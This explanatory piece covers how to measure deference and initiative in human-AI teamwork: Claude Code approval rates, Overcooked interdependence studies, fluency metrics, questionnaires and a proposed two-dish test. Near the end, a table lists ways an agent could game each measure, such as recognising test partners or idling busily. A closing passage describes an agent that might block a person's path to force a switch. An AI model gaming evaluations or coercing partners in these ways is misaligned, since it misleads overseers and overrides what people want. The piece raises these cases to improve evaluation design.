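The users with the most sessions in Anthropic's comparison are certainly unusual. The comparison covers people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so reaching 750 sessions by the time the analysis appeared in February 2026 would have taken about five sessions a day. Some of the rise may still be real, because people learn what they can trust a tool to do. To measure how much, researchers would have to follow the same people over time and account for those who left.

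Users also choose their tasks, so experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder work, as Anthropic acknowledges. In records of other companies' agents that run on Claude, people appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Involvement may be lower on complex tasks because people trust agents with difficult work, because approving every step of a long job is impractical, or because the people who attempt such jobs already prefer to leave the agent alone.

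Claude Code's users work mostly on software, which they can test before relying on it. A lawyer who receives a draft contract may need as much expertise to check it as to write it, and so has less reason to let the agent finish before reviewing its work.

Default settings also affect how often users approve actions manually. When Anthropic collected the February figures, new users had to approve each action unless they changed the default, so some of the apparent growth in trust may have been people finding the setting. Since August 2026, new sessions on most individual and team plans have started with the automated check instead. More sessions will now run without manual approval even if users' trust in the agent stays the same.

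## How to measure deference and initiative

How often users approve an agent's actions is a poor guide to who is leading, and so is the score that a person and an AI reach together. In Overcooked, a pair that serves four soups earns 80 points whether the AI followed the person's plan, the person followed the AI's, or one of them made all four soups while the other got in the way.

### Counting who depends on whom

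Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, measure how far each partner's actions depend on the other's. They describe each action by the facts it requires and the facts it makes true. For example, a cook can pick up an onion from a counter only if there is one on it, and another cook can make that true by putting one there. Action a by one player and a later action b by the other form an interdependence if

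add(a) ⊆ pre(b),

where add(a) is the set of facts that a makes true and pre(b) is the set that b requires.

An interdependence is constructive if the object also ends up in a soup that the pair serves and isn't passed in a circle. Two cooks who pass the same onion back and forth therefore don't raise the count.

Biswas and colleagues tested four agents that had trained with varied partners: Fictitious Co-Play, MEP, HSP and COLE. They used one kitchen where the two cooks had to work together to make a soup, and another where either cook could make one alone, although they could also pass onions over a counter. In the second kitchen, a pair of COLE agents and a pair of HSP agents each scored 120 points, but the COLE pair cooperated much more, averaging 10.2 constructive interdependences to the HSP pair's 1.8.

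The researchers then recruited 36 people, five of them for a pilot, to play one-minute rounds with the agents. In the table, an "opening" is something the person did that the agent could have built on, such as putting an onion on the counter.

| Agent | Cooperation optional: score | Constructive interdependences | Openings ignored | Cooperation required: score | Constructive interdependences | Openings ignored |
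|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2 | 1.9 | 70% | 56.9 | 11.4 | 38% |
| MEP | 50.0 | 0.9 | 82% | 44.1 | 8.7 | 40% |
| HSP | 41.1 | 1.4 | 81% | 60.6 | 12.1 | 41% |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 22.6 | 1.0 | 98% | 35.3 | 7.1 | 37% |

The correlation between score and constructive interdependence was 0.81 when the task required cooperation and 0.19 when it didn't. Biswas and colleagues conclude that the score is a reliable sign of cooperation only when the task requires it.

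The layout probably explains most of the higher correlation. When cooperation is required, each 20-point soup takes four exchanges, because three onions and a dish have to cross the counter. COLE's 56.9 points equal 2.84 soups, or 11.4 exchanges, which matches the number of interdependences in the table. The other agents' figures fit almost as well. In that kitchen the measure is little more than the score in different units, so it is informative only where the cooks can choose whether to cooperate.

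The number of handoffs doesn't show whose plan the pair used. The count rises by one if the person puts onions on the counter and the AI cooks them, or if they swap roles. Researchers could count the two directions separately, but the giver isn't always the leader. Someone who stands at the pot and waits for onions may have decided how to divide the work. Two cooks who each fill their own pot may also be working well together despite a low count. And a person who puts down an onion may only want to free their hands, not pass it to the AI.

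### Who commits first, and who gives way

A more direct measure is how often the AI settles on a convention before its partner does. But this measures only timing, and an agent that acts first may just be probing, as NestRL often was when its partners could make only some of the recipes.

Researchers can also measure uptake, which is how often the partner adopts the AI's convention when the AI commits first. NestRL's uptake was 84%. Uptake comes closer to measuring leadership, but it needs a baseline. Suppose a person makes tomato salad in 70% of games whatever the AI does. An AI that always starts a tomato salad would have an uptake of 70% without influencing the person, and an uptake of 84% would reflect only 14 points of influence. To find the baseline, researchers could include games in which the AI waits. Li and colleagues had their models solve mazes alone for a similar reason.

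Results also depend on the test partners. The existing agents that Biswas and colleagues compared with NestRL succeeded in about 95% of episodes with fixed partners but did poorly with adaptive ones.

### Idle time and concurrent activity

Robot researchers often measure fluency, meaning how smoothly two partners coordinate their actions. Hoffman (2019), in *Evaluating Fluency in Human-Robot Collaboration*, analyses four measures, usually expressed as shares of the total task time: the person's idle time, the robot's idle time, concurrent activity (when both are working) and functional delay. Functional delay is the gap between the end of one partner's action and the start of the other's next action. It is negative if a partner starts early, for instance if a robot begins to pick up an object before the person has finished putting it down (Isaacson, Rice and Boerkoel, *MAD-TN*).

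Suppose a job takes 100 seconds. The person works for 70 of them and the robot for 50, including 30 when both are working. The person's idle time is 30%, the robot's is 50% and concurrent activity is 30%. These figures would be the same whether the person or the robot had planned the job.

It is also unclear how well the measures capture what people notice. Hoffman showed people videos of a simulated person and robot working together. How fluent the work seemed correlated most strongly with functional delay and less strongly with the person's idle time, but not with the robot's idle time or concurrent activity. Weiss, Jacotin and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing the Fluency of Human-Robot Interactions*, repeated the test with videos of a real robot and about 50 viewers for each measure. Most ratings hardly changed between videos. The clearest result was that a team seemed more fluent when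 both partners spent more time busy together and less time idle together. In both studies, people only watched, so they never had to wait for the robot or hurry to keep up with it.

Idle time is especially hard to interpret. *Grip-that-there* (2021) notes that researchers usually take low idle time as a sign of fluency, but its participants may have had less idle time in one task because they were doing extra work to help the robot. The dish-rack trial also showed that a robot can reduce idle time by making people feel rushed. Concurrent activity isn't a suitable measure for every task. In *Optometrist's Algorithm for Personalizing Robot-Human Handovers* (2023), the robot had built-in delays, so the partners' actions hardly overlapped.

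### Asking the person

Questionnaires can detect that kind of pressure. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* introduces two and tests them with 409 people: 94 Hanabi players, 182 people who checked facts with a chatbot, and 133 drivers who used Tesla's trip planner. On the Perceived Cooperativity Scale, people rate 14 statements from 1 to 6, including one that the agent "made clear what it wanted to achieve". The Teaming Perception Scale has nine statements about the team, the partner and the person's own contribution. The drivers completed only the first scale.

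The Hanabi players gave human partners an average of 4.1 for cooperativity, a rule-based program 3.7 and a program trained by reinforcement learning 2.4. Their answers to the different statements were highly consistent. The researchers told players whether each partner was human before they answered, which may explain some of the small gap between the human partners and the rule-based program. Cooperativity ratings correlated strongly with how competent the partner seemed (0.74 on average), and the researchers have not yet linked them to task performance.

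Players' ratings of their own contribution barely changed across the three partners, averaging 4.5, 4.7 and 4.6, so these ratings are unlikely to show whether one partner did most of the work.

The researchers dropped a fifteenth statement, that the partner could realise the two "had different approaches to achieving the goal". It fitted poorly with the others, and players felt less sure of their answers to it. People may therefore find it hard to judge whether a partner has noticed a clash of conventions, which is close to what the statement described.

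People's impressions can also differ from what happened. When cooperation was optional in the *Who is Helping Whom?* trial, people rated their agreement that their partner had responded to their attempts to work together at an average of 3.33 out of 5. This was significantly above the midpoint of 3, although the agents had ignored most of those attempts.

### A test that separates the two errors

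None of these measures shows whether an AI should have followed or led in a particular game. That can be judged in the two-dish example because the best result with each partner is known. As before, the person's usual dish earns 20 points a round and the other dish earns 30. An adaptive partner switches to the other dish after the AI has made it for two rounds.

An AI that knew its partner's type could earn 200 points over ten rounds with the fixed partner and 240 with the adaptive one. Subtracting an agent's score from these figures gives two separate losses:

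| Agent | Score with fixed partner | Loss from too much steering | Score with adaptive partner | Loss from too much deference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows | 200 | 0 | 200 | 40 |
| Always leads | 0 | 200 | 240 | 0 |
| Probes for two rounds, then gives way | 160 | 40 | 240 | 0 |

If half the partners are fixed and half are adaptive, the agent that always follows and the agent that probes both average 200 points, but they can be told apart by where they lose points. The follower loses points only when it defers to people who would have switched, and the prober loses points only when it tests people who wouldn't have.

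No agent can avoid both losses with a stranger, because it has to give up two rounds to find out whether the partner will adapt. The prober loses 40 points this way. Over 20 rounds, the follower's loss grows to 140 points while the prober's stays at 40, so the test should include games of different lengths.

### When the AI is wrong about the better dish

So far, the AI has been right that the other dish is better. Suppose instead that the person's usual dish earns 30 and the other earns 20, but the AI believes the reverse. The best possible score is now 300 with either partner:

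| Agent | Score with fixed partner | Loss | Score with adaptive partner | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows | 300 | 0 | 300 | 0 |
| Always leads | 0 | 300 | 160 | 140 |
| Probes for two rounds, then gives way | 240 | 60 | 160 | 140 |

The prober did as well as possible with the adaptive partner in the original game, but here it loses 140 points because the partner goes along with its mistake. The test should therefore include games in which the AI is wrong but isn't told so, and should record the losses from misjudgement separately.

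It would then reward an agent that checks first. Suppose the AI makes the person's dish in round 1, sees how many points it earns, and probes only if the other dish still seems better. When the AI is wrong about the person's dish, it finds out immediately and loses nothing. When it is right, it still earns 160 with the fixed partner, and it earns 20 + 7 × 30 = 230 with the adaptive one. Checking loses only 10 points with the adaptive partner when the AI is right, and it avoids losing 60 or 140 when the AI is wrong.

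The check doesn't help if the AI overrates its own dish, because the AI learns the dish's true value only after the person has switched. If the person switches in round 3 and needs another two rounds to switch back, the pair ends with 20 + 5 × 30 = 170 points, only 10 more than if they had kept making the worse dish. The test should include both kinds of mistake.

### Turning the test into a training target

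A designer could train an agent to minimise

w_D × D + w_S × S + w_M × M,

where D, S and M are the losses from too much deference, too much steering and misjudgement, averaged over all games, and each w is a weight. With equal weights, this is the same as maximising the average score, because the best possible score in each game doesn't depend on the agent. Separating the losses changes the training only if the designer weights them differently. For example, if steering losses count double in the original ten-round game, probing pays only when more than two-thirds of partners adapt, instead of more than half.

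The mix of partners and payoffs also determines what the agent learns. Suppose three-quarters of partners adapt and the AI is wrong about the person's dish in a quarter of games. With equal weights, the average loss is 22.5 points for the agent that always follows, 37.5 for the prober and 13.1 for the agent that checks before probing. If only half adapt, the follower's loss falls to 15 and the checking agent's rises to 18.8, so training would favour the follower. The designer therefore needs to estimate realistically how often people adapt and how often the AI is wrong.

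The training partners should include some who can use only certain conventions, as in ConventionPlay, and some who wait for the AI to commit, as in NestRL. They should also vary in how long they take to switch, or the agent could learn to probe for exactly two rounds. In some games the conventions should be worth the same, so that the agent also learns when there is nothing to gain from steering. An extra penalty for each round the AI persists after a clear refusal would discourage stubbornness that the score alone might not penalize.

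Designers could also reward cooperation directly. In a preliminary experiment, Biswas and colleagues added 0.3 times the constructive interdependence to the task reward for Fictitious Co-Play, MEP and HSP. The agents' constructive interdependence rose during training, while their task scores stayed about the same. The experiment compared training curves, so it doesn't show whether people would work better with the retrained agents.

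An agent could game any of these measures if its reward depended on them:

| Measure | How an agent could game it |
|---|---|
| Constructive interdependence | Pass every onion over the counter, even when carrying it would be quicker |
| Committing first | Grab an ingredient at once and drop it if the partner disagrees |
| Uptake | Predict the partner's choice and start on it a moment earlier |
| Idle time and concurrent activity | Keep moving without doing anything useful |
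| Questionnaires | Give way conspicuously on things that don't matter |
| Losses in the two-dish test | Learn to recognise the test partners and their habits |

It would be safer to train on the losses, test with partners the agent has never worked with, and keep the other measures out of the reward. If uptake isn't rewarded, training doesn't encourage the agent to inflate it, so it remains useful for finding out how the agent earned its score.

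### When the person's goal differs from the score

All three losses are calculated as if the score measured what the person wants. Suppose the other dish again scores 30 and the usual one 20, but the person values the usual dish at 30 a round and the other at only 10. The person still switches after two rounds, because making different dishes is worth nothing to either of them. The prober scores 240 and has no loss in the table. But to the person, those ten rounds are worth 80, compared with 300 if the AI had followed. The follower would have a loss in the table for too much deference, even though it did exactly what the person wanted.

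More games of the same kind wouldn't reveal this error. In a laboratory, researchers could pay each participant according to private values that the AI can't see, and use those values to calculate the losses. Biswas and colleagues plan to study tasks in which the person has hidden goals. Outside a laboratory, nobody knows the best possible result for the person, but researchers could ask people what they want before and after the task, in case they change their minds.

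Even when the person does want the highest score, the losses don't measure how the AI got them to switch. An agent that blocked the way to the onions could do as well on this test as one that asked the person to switch.
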